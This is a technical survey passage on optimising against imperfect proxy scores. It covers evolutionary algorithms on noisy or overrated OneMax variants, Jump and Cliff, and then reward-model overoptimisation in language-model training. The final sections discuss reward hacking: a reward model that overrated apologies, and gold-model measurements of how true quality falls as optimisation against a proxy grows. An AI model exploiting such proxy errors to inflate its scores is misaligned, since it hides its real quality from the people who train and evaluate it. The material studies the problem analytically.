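Friedrich and colleagues also ran the algorithms on strings of length n, from 100 to 1,000 bits, with normal and with geometric errors of variance 5. Each run started from a string with half ones and lasted n² rounds, and they averaged 100 runs per setting. Neither hill-climber ever sampled a string with more than 60% ones, and the percentage fell towards 50% as n grew. Random search, which draws a new string independently every round, did significantly better than both, and random local search came last.

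The climbers did badly even with normal errors. This is compatible with the order-n result, which describes the limit of very long strings. With a variance of 5 and n = 1,000, a rough calculation gives a few dozen accepted steps, which would raise the share of ones by only two or three percentage points.

Random search wins because it compares very different strings. The number of ones in a random string of 1,000 bits has a standard deviation of 15.8, while the errors have a standard deviation of only 2.2. The highest-scoring of a million random strings therefore has about 576 ones, close to the most that any of them has. A hill-climber compares strings that differ by a single 1, so a typical error is more than twice the difference it needs to detect. Once it gets stuck, it spends the rest of its budget rescoring the same 1,000 neighbours, whose scores never change.

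The experiments recorded the string with the most ones, which a designer who sees only the proxy could not identify. This hardly affects the result for random search, where the string with the highest proxy score has almost as many ones.

Random search can't get much further, though. Friedrich and colleagues show that in any polynomial number of rounds, the number of ones in the best string it finds exceeds half the string's length by at most a constant times √(n log n). A search needs to compare distant strings and also use what it learns from them.

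### Why the compact genetic algorithm gets through

With K set to √n log n, the compact genetic algorithm reached the all-ones string in every run of these experiments. Friedrich and colleagues prove that, for normal errors of any fixed variance σ², the algorithm finds a string with n(1 − ε) ones in at most order K·σ²·√n rounds, under the same condition on K as with fresh noise.

The proof relies on the algorithm almost never drawing the same string twice. With n = 1,000 and every probability p_i at 0.9, two draws agree at a given bit with probability 0.82, and at all 1,000 bits with probability about 10⁻⁸⁶. Every score therefore comes with a new error. Frozen error then has the same effect on the algorithm as fresh noise, so the earlier proof for noisy OneMax applies.

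Averaging works here because it combines scores of different strings rather than repeated scores of the same string. Thousands of strings with a 1 at position 40 each have their own error, and these errors largely cancel in p_40. The argument weakens near the end of the search, when the probabilities approach 1 and the same strings start to recur. This is another reason to set the target at n(1 − ε) ones.

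### A few overrated strings

Rugged OneMax adds an error to every string's score. A proxy may instead score most candidates correctly and a few very inaccurately. Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt (2025), in *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima*, model this by adding a fixed bonus d to the scores of a randomly chosen share r of all strings and leaving the other scores correct.

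They compare the (1+λ) EA, which uses plus selection, with the (1,λ) EA, which uses comma selection. Both must find a string that scores at least n − k, where k is small compared with n. For suitable values of λ and r, the comma version needs order n log n evaluations, as it would without any bonuses, while the plus version needs order (n log n)/r. If one string in 10,000 has a bonus (r = 1/10,000), the plus version is slower by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants.

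The factor 1/r arises when the plus version reaches a string with a bonus. A copy without a bonus could replace that string only if it had about d more ones, which is very unlikely close to the optimum. The next parent therefore has to have a bonus too, and only a share r of the copies with more ones do. The search still makes progress because the strings with a bonus form a OneMax problem of their own, with every score raised by d. Jorritsma and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, plus selection takes at most order n log n times as long as comma selection.

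This limit disappears when the bonuses differ in size. *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024) analyses a case in which each overrated string has its own random bonus. The plus version then tends to replace one overrated string with another that has a larger bonus and fewer 1s.

Suppose n = 1,000 and one string in a hundred has an exponentially distributed bonus with a mean of 2.5 points. The current parent has 980 ones and a bonus of 5.

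| Neighbours of the parent | With one 1 fewer | With one 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 980 | 20 |
| Bonus needed to replace the parent | 6 | 4 |
| Average number with a large enough bonus | 0.89 | 0.04 |

A single-bit change is therefore about 22 times as likely to move the search to a worse string as to a better one. The worse string has 979 ones and an average bonus of 8.5. With a bonus of that size, there is an 80% chance that no neighbour can replace it. When none can, the search has to flip at least two bits at once, which takes roughly 30,000 copies on average, and the string it finds will usually have two fewer ones.

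Lengler and colleagues prove that this happens to almost every run that gets near the top. They give lower bounds on the number of evaluations the plus version needs to first come close to the all-ones string, where c is a different positive constant in each row.

| Distribution of the bonus | Evaluations needed by plus selection, at least |
|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(n^c) |
| Normal | n^(c·log n/(log log n)²) |
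| Power law with P(bonus ≥ x) proportional to x^(1−τ) | about n^(c(τ−1))/r |

The first two grow faster than any polynomial. The bound for power laws is only polynomial, and it gets smaller as the tail gets heavier. This bound is the time needed to find one more string with a very large bonus, and such strings are more common under a power law, so a smaller bound does not mean that heavy tails make the problem easier. Lengler and colleagues do not show that plus selection ever gets close to the optimum in polynomial time in this case.

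Comma selection still needs only on the order of n log n evaluations to reach the target score. The size of the bonus doesn't affect how it escapes an overrated parent, because it loses that parent as soon as a round produces no identical copy of it.

In one of their runs, with n = 150 and eight copies per round, the comma version reached the target in fewer than 400 rounds. The plus version soon got stuck, then gained bonus while losing ones. When they stopped it after a billion rounds, it had not accepted a new string in the last 975 million.

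### Bonuses with an upper limit

A cap on the bonus makes plus selection much less harmful. Once a search has found a string with a bonus near the cap, no other string has a much larger bonus, so the search can improve its score further only by gaining ones, much as in the model with equal bonuses.

Lengler and colleagues tested this with exponentially distributed bonuses capped at various values. The running time was roughly proportional to 1/(r·P(bonus ≥ cap)), where P is the probability before capping. With a mean bonus of 2.5 points, raising the cap from 5 to 10 would make the search about seven times slower.

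They also compared uncapped exponential bonuses with bonuses spread evenly between 0 and 4. With exponential bonuses and a length of only 90 bits, most plus runs had not finished after a million rounds, while every comma run finished. Bonuses between 0 and 4 slowed the plus version much less.

A designer can sometimes impose such a cap, for example by limiting the range of a reward model's score. But the cap has to apply to the error, because if candidates differ widely in true value, a cap on the whole score still leaves room for a mediocre candidate with a large error.

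### How many copies comma selection may make

Comma selection differs from plus selection only in rounds that produce no identical copy of the parent. Their share is about 0.63^λ, so with many copies the advantage disappears. With few copies, the search loses good parents too often to hold its position near the target. Ignoring a small safety margin on each side, the proofs allow

2.18·ln(n/k) < λ < 2.18·ln(1/r).

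For n = 10,000, a target of 9,900 and a bonus for one string in 10,000, this gives between about 10 and 20 copies.

| Copies per round, λ | Rounds with no identical copy | Rounds with an improved copy at 9,900 ones | Rounds with an overrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 830 |
| 20 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 500 |

With five copies, the search slips back more often than it improves. With twelve, it improves far more often than it slips back, and it leaves an overrated string after about 250 rounds, well before it is likely to meet another. With twenty, it would stay on such a string for thousands of rounds.

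The upper limit depends on r, which the designer usually doesn't know. The proofs also require r to be much smaller than k/n, because otherwise the search would keep finding new overrated strings before it could improve. This condition may be stricter than necessary, since comma selection succeeded in the 150-bit run even though the condition did not hold.

Comma selection cannot find the exact optimum efficiently for any λ in this range. Near the optimum, improvements are so rare that the search would need more copies to hold its position, but with more copies it could no longer escape overrated strings. Jorritsma and colleagues therefore set a target slightly below n.

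Comma selection has no general advantage on landscapes with local optima either. *Does Comma Selection Help to Cope with Local Optima?* proves that, with any reasonable settings, comma selection is essentially no faster than plus selection on the jump function, a standard test problem with a local optimum.

An alternative for a plus search that gets stuck is to restart it. This helps if the run was unlucky, since a new run may take a path that avoids the overrated strings. But the errors are the same in every run, so restarting doesn't help if they are unfavourable. When the bonuses are random in size and common enough to trap almost every run, most restarts will get stuck too.

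### The string held and the highest-scoring string seen

In a plus search, the current parent is always the highest-scoring string so far, but in a comma search the two can differ, so the designer has to decide which one to use. The runtime results don't settle this, because the count ends when the search first scores a string at the target.

Suppose the designer stores every string and its score, and at the end takes the highest-scoring one. This brings elitism back for the final choice, but it costs much less there than during the search. Let c be the highest-scoring string in the record and a the truly best one. Since U(c) ≥ U(a),

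V(a) − V(c) ≤ b(c) − b(a),

so the loss is at most the difference between their errors. In the example with n = 10,000, a run of 100,000 evaluations meets about ten overrated strings. If their bonuses are exponential with a mean of 2.5, the largest is about 7 points on average. The designer would therefore typically lose at most 7 ones out of about 9,900. A plus search can lose far more to the same bonuses, because an overrated parent blocks the improvements that would have come after it.

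Taking the current parent instead avoids most overrated strings, but the search may have just moved to a worse string or a new overrated one. In the compact genetic algorithm, the designer can avoid relying on any single score by setting each bit to 1 if its probability is above 1/2.

Meeting the target score is also weaker evidence than it seems, since part of the score may come from a bonus. Jorritsma and colleagues limit the bonus to k, so a string that scores n − k has at most 2k zeros. Lengler and colleagues set no such limit, and they note that on short strings a plus search can reach the target by collecting bonus instead of ones. Their lower bounds hold for both the proxy score and the actual number of ones.

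### What the models leave out

Both models use OneMax as the true objective, so a correct bit always helps. Lengler and colleagues leave open whether comma selection copes equally well when the same bonuses distort LeadingOnes or other functions, and whether other non-elitist rules, such as tournament selection, would do as well.

A more serious limitation is that both models draw each string's error independently. Learned models rarely have independent errors, because they tend to give similar inputs similar scores and make similar errors on them.

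Errors shared only by close neighbours need not mislead the compact genetic algorithm. For most of the search, the strings it compares differ in many bits, so their errors are nearly independent. The algorithm fails when the same error applies across the whole search space. For example, if n = 100 and the proxy wrongly adds two points for every zero among the first 20 bits, each of those bits scores one point more as a zero than as a one, whatever the other bits are.

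The proxy is now an ordinary OneMax problem with a different optimum, a string of 20 zeros followed by 80 ones. It has no false peaks, so comma selection's ability to escape them doesn't help. The compact genetic algorithm averages over thousands of strings, but the proxy scores them all with the same error, so averaging doesn't remove it. Every method that solves OneMax will find this string efficiently and stop at a true value of 80.

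## Getting past local optima of the true objective

The false peaks in the previous section all came from errors in the proxy. Many true objectives also have local optima of their own, and a search can stop at one even when every score is exact. For instance, an instruction may need both a worked example and a sentence explaining how to use it, but adding only one of them may make the answers worse.

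### Jump and Cliff

Theorists study this difficulty with two variants of OneMax. One is Jump, which has a gap of k bits just below the optimum. An n-bit string scores its number of ones plus k if it has at most n − k ones or is all ones. The strings in between score only their number of zeros. With n = 100 and k = 3, a string with 97 ones scores 100, one with 98 scores 2, one with 99 scores 1, and the string of all ones scores 103.

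| Ones | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump score | 98 | 99 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 103 |

The (1+1) EA reaches 97 ones in about 700 evaluations. From there it accepts only another string with 97 ones or the optimum. To produce the optimum, mutation must flip the three remaining zeros and nothing else, which has probability (1/100)³ · 0.99⁹⁷, or one in 2.65 million. A gap of four bits raises the expected wait to 262 million evaluations, and for a gap of k bits in a string of length n, the wait is of order nᵏ. Random local search never crosses the gap because it flips only one bit at a time.

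A higher mutation rate helps a little. If three bits flip on average instead of one, the wait for k = 3 falls from 2.65 million to about 710,000 evaluations. *Does Comma Selection Help to Cope with Local Optima?*, by Benjamin Doerr, notes that the gain from higher mutation rates depends only on k, so for a fixed k the wait is still of order nᵏ.

In Cliff, a string of n bits scores its number of ones until about two thirds of its bits are ones. From that point on, it scores its number of ones minus a third of n. With n = 99, the drop comes at 66 ones.

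| Ones | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 98 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff score | 64 | 65 | 33 | 34 | 65 | 66 |

A search that never accepts a lower score has to flip at least 33 zeros at once to escape a string with 65 ones. But beyond the drop, the scores rise steadily to the optimum, so a search that accepts one step to a lower score can climb the rest of the way. In Jump, by contrast, the scores inside the gap lead back to the local optimum.

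This difference also determines whether restarts help. As Doerr points out, a hill-climber on Jump returns to the local optimum from every starting string except the global optimum and its n neighbours. For n = 100, that leaves 101 useful starting strings out of about 10³⁰. On Cliff with n = 99, random local search reaches the global optimum from about one random start in 2,600, because a few starts already lie beyond the drop, so restarting is practical at that length. With n = 999, only about one start in 10²⁶ succeeds.

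### Crossover between different parents

Two strings at Jump's local optimum may have their zeros in different places, and crossover can then combine their ones. Suppose mutation follows uniform crossover. At each position where the parents differ, crossover gives the child a one with probability 1/2. To reach the optimum from there, mutation has to flip any zeros the parents share and leave their shared ones unchanged. With n = 100 and k = 3, the chance of producing the optimum depends heavily on how many zeros the parents share.

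| Zeros in the same position | Chance that the child is the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 165 |
| 1 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 2 | 1 in 105,000 |
| 3 (identical parents) | 1 in 2.65 million |

Two random strings with 97 ones have no zero in common 91% of the time, but the strings in a population are not independent. The first to reach the local optimum outscores the rest, and its copies soon replace them. After that, a string can move its zeros only if mutation flips a zero and a one together, which happens in about 1% of mutated copies. Theorists have found it hard to prove that the population becomes diverse again and stays diverse.

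Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4ᵏ/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, trace the problem back to the first proof that crossover helps, by Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener in 2002. Jansen and Wegener studied a (μ+1) genetic algorithm, which is the (μ+1) EA with crossover added, and showed that mutation spreads the zeros until at most μ/(2k) strings have a zero at any given position. A parent has k zeros, so it shares a zero position with at most half the population, and at least half of all pairs share none. Crossover between such a pair sets all 2k differing bits to one with probability 4⁻ᵏ.

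The proof needed crossover to be very rare, with probability p_c at most of order 1/(kn), because Jansen and Wegener could not rule out that crossover itself destroys diversity. For n = 100 and k = 3, that means about one crossover in 300 rounds.

Later work removed this restriction but proved a smaller benefit. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) shows that crossover and mutation together quickly produce a burst of diversity. Its proof guarantees only that the two parents often differ somewhere, as in the third row of the table, so crossover reduces the runtime by about a factor of n, to order nᵏ⁻¹ log n. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023) proves that crossover reduces the runtime by a factor of at least order n for every population larger than a constant times ln n.

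Opris and colleagues prove much more diversity. In their algorithm, a constant share of all crossovers take place between parents with no zero in common, which gives a runtime of order

μn log k + 4ᵏ/p_c.

The population has to be at least of order kn, and p_c at most of order 1/k, which is a constant for any fixed gap. Unlike the standard algorithm, theirs also produces several children from each pair of parents, and only the best of these competes for a place in the population. They conjecture that the standard algorithm does equally well, and earlier experiments support this.

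A designer can also enforce diversity. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* analyses seven ways to do this. When several strings tie for the lowest score, for example, the algorithm can delete a duplicate first, or keep the strings that differ most from one another. According to Doerr, the best of the bounds for these methods is of order n log n + 4ᵏ.

Crossover can also take a majority vote among three parents at each bit. If no two of them have a zero in the same place, the vote produces the optimum. Three independent strings with 97 ones out of 100 meet this condition about 76% of the time. Doerr cites a proof that this method finds the optimum in order n log n evaluations if the parents come from suitably separated populations, even for gaps up to almost √n.

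Jump is unusually well suited to crossover because every string at the local optimum already has the right value at nearly every position. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) says that crossover copes remarkably well in a few such examples, but that it is unclear how far they generalise.

### The compact genetic algorithm

The compact genetic algorithm needs no special measures to maintain diversity on Jump. Doerr cites a runtime of order n log n plus a term that is exponential in k but independent of n.

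The case of n = 100 and k = 3 shows why. Suppose every stored probability has risen to 0.94. The strings drawn have 94 ones on average, and only about 5% of these strings fall into the gap. Among the rest, strings with more ones still score higher, as on OneMax. About one draw in 490 is already the string of all ones, and at a probability of 0.97 the chance is one in 21. The algorithm varies all the bits at once, so it is likely to draw the optimum before the gap affects many of its comparisons.

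This works only if the probabilities rise together and none falls to zero by chance. Wide gaps remain difficult. For k = 20, the probabilities stop rising at around 0.8, where only one draw in five billion is the optimum.

### Accepting a worse string

Comma selection can also escape a local optimum, because it always discards the parent. Jens Jägersküpper and Tobias Storch proved in 2007 that this helps on Cliff. If λ, the number of copies per round, is at least 5 ln n, the (1,λ) EA finds the optimum in order exp(5λ) evaluations, while the (1+λ) EA almost certainly needs at least n^(n/4). Doerr points out that the bound for the (1,λ) EA is still of order n²⁵ at the best permitted λ, 5 ln n.

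The guarantee is weak because the search needs many copies per round to climb, but is more likely to cross the drop with few. With n = 99 and a parent at 65 ones, each copy has about a 17% chance of having 66 or more ones. All λ copies must do so in the same round, because a single copy that stays below the drop will outscore the others. The search needs at least roughly ten copies to hold its position near the optimum, and with ten, all of them cross in one round in 58 million. With 23 copies, or 5 ln n, this happens in about one round in 10¹⁸. Even after crossing, the search can fall back in later rounds.

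One solution is to vary the number of copies during the run. *Hard Problems are Easier for Success-based Parameter Control* (2022) describes a (1,λ) EA that makes fewer copies after an improvement and more after a failure, and resets λ, the number of copies, when it grows too large. Just after a reset, the search makes few copies, so it can easily step down the cliff. λ then grows enough for the search to climb the other side. This algorithm solves Cliff in order n log n evaluations.

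The success does not carry over to OneMax with randomly overrated strings, where a fixed λ worked well in the previous section. Lengler and Sturm (2024) prove in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms Are Slow on Multimodal Landscapes* that the adjustment slows comma selection down as much as plus selection on this problem. When progress stalls, the rule makes more copies, which keep an overrated parent in place.

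On Jump, comma selection doesn't help. Doerr proves this by comparing the benefit of a step into the gap with its probability. Being one bit further into the gap makes the final leap about n times as likely, but with enough copies per round, the chance that the search accepts such a step is at most about 1/n². With n = 100, k = 3 and ten copies, the search enters the gap only if all ten copies land there, which happens about once in 3·10¹⁹ rounds. The direct leap to the optimum happens once in 265,000 rounds.

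Keeping several parents, as in the (μ,λ) EA, still leaves no useful setting of λ for comma selection on Jump. An earlier theorem by Lehre shows that this algorithm needs exponential time on any problem with few optima if λ is clearly below eμ, or about 2.7μ. Doerr proves that from λ = 2μ upwards, comma selection is no faster than plus selection on Jump, apart from lower-order terms. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every value of λ.

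Which result matters more in practice depends on the objective. Doerr suspects that difficult real problems are more like Jump than Cliff, in that they have a local optimum that attracts the search from a wide area, but leaves the judgement to the reader.

Some single-candidate methods accept a worse string with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) analyses one of them, taken from population genetics, and finds that it beats the (1+1) EA on a version of Cliff with an adjustable drop. The advantage is large when the drop is large, although both methods then need a long time. Such a method crosses the valley step by step, so it is limited by the valley's depth, whereas the (1+1) EA has to jump over the valley and is limited by its width.

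### Narrow peaks and tournament selection

Tournament selection can also give up the best string. Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2021) show in *Non-elitist evolutionary algorithms excel in fitness landscapes with sparse deceptive regions* that it can succeed where both plus and comma selection fail.

They consider objectives with a path of short steps to the optimum, on which some earlier strings score higher than later ones. These earlier strings form the deceptive region, and the lower-scoring stretch after them is the valley. The deceptive region has to be sparse, meaning that only a small share ε of the strings at any given distance from one of its members also belong to it. The valley has to be dense, meaning that each string there has at least αn one-bit neighbours that are at least as far along the path.

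In their hardest example, a narrow trail of high-scoring strings leads to a dead end, while a wide region with lower scores leads to the optimum. An elitist search that keeps the μ best strings soon has all μ on the trail, and then discards every string from the wide region. Dang and colleagues prove that every elitist algorithm of this kind, including those with crossover, needs exponential time in the worst case. The tie-breaking rules that worked on Jump do not help, because they only choose between strings with equal scores.

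Tournament selection limits how far a narrow peak can spread. Suppose each parent is the best of three randomly drawn strings, mutation flips one bit on average, and a share γ of the population is on the peak. A tournament then selects a peak string with probability 1 − (1 − γ)³. About 37% of its offspring are exact copies, and nearly all the others fall off the peak. In the next generation, the share on the peak is therefore about

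0.37·(1 − (1 − γ)³).

When γ is small, this is about 1.1γ, so the share grows by 10% per generation. As the share grows, tournaments more often pit peak strings against each other, which slows the growth until the share levels off at about 10%. Under comma selection with λ = 3μ, the number of peak strings among the parents also grows by 10% per generation, but it continues at that rate until every parent is a peak string.

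The other 90% of the population can continue through the valley. A string that ranks just below the peak strings becomes a parent about 2.4 times per generation. If α is 1/4, about 46% of its offspring are at least as far along the path, so the number of its descendants grows by about 12% per generation despite their lower scores.

This balance depends on the mutation rate. For α = 1/4 and a very sparse peak, the conditions in Dang and colleagues' theorem hold, and the search takes polynomial time, if mutation flips between about 0.92 and 1.10 bits on average. With less mutation, the peak strings take up too many places, and with more, the population loses good strings faster than it can copy them.

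These proofs use artificial objectives, but there is some evidence from a more practical problem. In experiments on set cover, *Escaping Local Optima with Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) finds that non-elitist algorithms can do better than elitist ones and that mutation rates close to the upper limit sometimes help.

### When noise helps

Fresh noise can also make a search accept a worse string, and Sudholt gives an example in which this is useful. His test problem, Hurdle, has many small peaks on a slope that rises towards the optimum. A string with z zeros scores

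−⌈z/w⌉ − (z mod w)/w,

where w is the distance between peaks and ⌈z/w⌉ means z/w rounded up. The scores for w = 4 show two of the peaks, at eight and four zeros.

| Zeros | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle score | −2 | −2.75 | −2.5 | −2.25 | −1 | −1.75 |

Without noise, random local search stops at the first peak it reaches. The (1+1) EA needs on the order of nʷ evaluations because it must flip w bits at once to escape. Sudholt adds one-bit noise with probability p and has random local search rescore its parent in every round.

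With n = 100 and w = 14, the last peak before the optimum is at 14 zeros. A flip produces a string with 13 zeros 14% of the time. That string scores lower than its parent, but the search accepts it if noise makes the parent look like a string with 13 zeros or the copy look like one with 14. One of these errors happens with probability about p. From 13 zeros, the next flip leads back to the peak 87% of the time and to 12 zeros 13% of the time. From 12 zeros, the search can climb towards the optimum without needing more errors.

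Crossing this peak therefore takes about 1/(p · 0.14 · 0.13), or 55/p, rounds on average. A typical run also has to cross peaks at 42 and 28 zeros, for a total of about 74/p. For p = 1/600, that is about 44,000 rounds, whereas the (1+1) EA without noise would need on the order of 10²⁸. Sudholt proves a bound of order n²/(pw²) + n log n for p up to 1/(6n) and w of at least 2 log n.

The benefit has several limits:

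- **The amount of noise.** In Sudholt's experiments with n = 100 and w = 14, random local search was efficient for p between about 1/1,000 and 1/16. From 1/8 upwards, the average time rose sharply, as it does on OneMax when noise undoes progress too often.
- **The mutation operator.** With peaks only six bits apart, random local search still succeeded. The (1+1) EA found the optimum in just one of the thousands of runs across all noise levels, because it can flip several bits at once and so easily jumps back to the previous peak.
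- **The number of copies.** With eight copies per round, random local search failed in almost every run at the noise levels where one copy was enough. From 13 zeros, at least one of eight copies nearly always returns to the peak at 14 and outscores the rest.
- **The shape of the objective.** Each peak on Hurdle is higher than the one before, so the search makes progress whenever it crosses one. Jump has no such slope inside its gap, and with k = 3 the search would need a new scoring error for each of the first two steps.

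Averaging repeated scores would remove this benefit along with the noise. But a designer has no reason to prefer a noisy scorer. Sudholt repeats an earlier argument that noise can't improve the best possible algorithm for a problem, because that algorithm could add noise of its own. In his example, noise compensates for a poor choice of algorithm by making an elitist search non-elitist.

### Crossing to a false peak

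All these methods use only the scores, so a method that can cross a valley to a better true optimum should also be able to cross one to a peak that exists only in the proxy. None of these papers tests this inference.

Suppose the proxy is Jump with n = 100 and k = 3, but the string of all ones, which it scores at 103, is actually worthless. A (1+1) EA run for 100,000 evaluations has only about a 4% chance of finding that string, so it will almost always end with a good string of 97 ones. A genetic algorithm whose parents have no zeros in common needs about 165 crossovers to find the worthless string, and elitism then keeps it. The genetic algorithm therefore gives a worse result here because it searches more effectively, and nobody could tell from the scores alone.

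## Errors that similar candidates share: reward models and molecule design

Comparing many strings doesn't remove an error that all of them share, as in the earlier example of a proxy that overrates zeros at 20 positions. A shared error can even make true value fall, on average, with each gain in score.

### Why a population cannot average out a shared error

Suppose a proxy counts the ones in a string of 100 bits. For 80 of the bits, a one adds a point to the true value, so the proxy is right about them. For the other 20, a one subtracts 5 points, and the designer doesn't know which bits these are. A random string has about 40 ones among the first group and 10 among the second, so its true value is about 40 − 50 = −10. The best possible string has a true value of 80. The string of all ones, which has the highest proxy score, has a true value of 80 − 100 = −20.

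The compact genetic algorithm goes wrong here too. At a position where a one is harmful, strings with a one score one point higher on the proxy, on average, than strings with a zero, although their true score is five points lower. More comparisons only measure this wrong difference more precisely.

No other search method can do better from the scores alone. They reveal how many ones a string has but not which positions are costly. If the costly positions are a random 20 of the 100, a string with u ones has u/5 of them at costly positions on average, however the search found it. Its average true value is therefore

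0.8u − 5·0.2u = −0.2u.

| Search | Ones reached | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| One random string | 50 | −10 |
| Best-scoring of 1,000 random strings | about 66 | −13 |
| Hill-climber that stalls under fresh noise with σ = 1 | about 76 | −15 |
| Any search that finds the proxy's optimum | 100 | −20 |

The better a method is at raising the score, the worse its result. Fresh noise even helps here, because it stops the climber early.

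Real proxies are usually more reliable on ordinary candidates than on extreme ones. We can model this by adding a point to the true value for each 1 in the string, but subtracting 8 points for each 1 beyond the twelfth among the 20 special bits. Only 13% of random strings have more than twelve 1s among those bits, so the proxy is nearly right at first. As the score rises from 50 to 100, the average true value rises from 48 to a peak of about 54, at around 64 1s, and then falls to 36. Random local search passes the peak after about 30 evaluations and reaches the string of all 1s after about 450. The highest-scoring of 1,000 random strings ends up close to the peak because random sampling rarely produces a much higher score.

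*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Any instruction that makes a language model apologise would score higher because of this error, and so would most small variations of that instruction.

### Measuring the damage with a gold reward model

Finding the point where the true objective starts to fall requires measuring it for a very large number of answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results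 with the gold model.

They compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which makes it a population search with a single generation. Reinforcement learning changes the language model in small steps, each starting from the result of the last, and in this respect resembles hill-climbing. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

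R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. At short distances, α determines how fast the gold reward rises, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the gold reward peaks at n = 100, for example, the curve predicts a return to the starting level at about five million answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. This curve is probably inaccurate very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

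Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and found that it still fitted when they drew up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the labels hardly better than chance.

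Changing the size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This suggests the damage depends mainly on the scorer, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

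Comparing the proxies with the gold model cannot detect errors that they share. If the gold model scores confident language too highly, for example, the proxies will learn to do the same, and confident answers will be counted as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues cite the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to human judges.

Researchers still use the design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to newer language models, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold standard. "Reward hacking" means raising a reward by exploiting its faults. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

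Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In effect, the language model becomes its own reward model and gives an answer y the implicit reward β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where β here sets the strength of the KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. With a weak penalty, the quality of the models' summaries, as judged by GPT-4, peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then fell.

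Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore show the rise and fall but do not determine its exact form. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on answer length as a sign of quality. Penalising length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not prevent overoptimisation.

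### Why KL divergence does not compare methods fairly

As KL divergence increases, best-of-n sampling raises the gold reward sooner than reinforcement learning does, and also starts to lower it sooner. But divergence grows only like log n in best-of-n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Because the two methods use divergence so differently, the earlier decline does not mean that best-of-n exploits the proxy more readily.

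Much of that divergence may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose a model opens one answer in a thousand with a certain greeting, and training makes it open every answer that way. If the greeting affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score, both stay the same, but the model has moved log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from its starting point. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of only 5.9 nats. A tiny divergence can also raise the average reward a great deal if it makes a few extremely high-scoring answers slightly more common, as in the earlier examples of heavy-tailed rewards.

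Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise, although it works well within one method. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

A later theoretical result supports the first part of this picture. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest possible gain in reward for a given divergence and finds that best-of-n comes close to it. With a penalty of weight λ on the divergence, the best gain is

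λ·[KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)].

The paper says this disproves the widespread belief that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. But the formula does give square-root growth when rewards are normally distributed. If the rewards have standard deviation 1 and optimisation raises their average by m, then λ = 1/m and each divergence is m²/2, so the formula gives a gain of m, which equals √(2·KL). With other distributions, the gain can follow a different curve.

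### How much preference data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not describe the effect with a simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

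where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p the share of all responses that could answer a given question.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of which are relevant to the question. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best of about 2pM responses. That advantage grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, as in the optimiser's curse.

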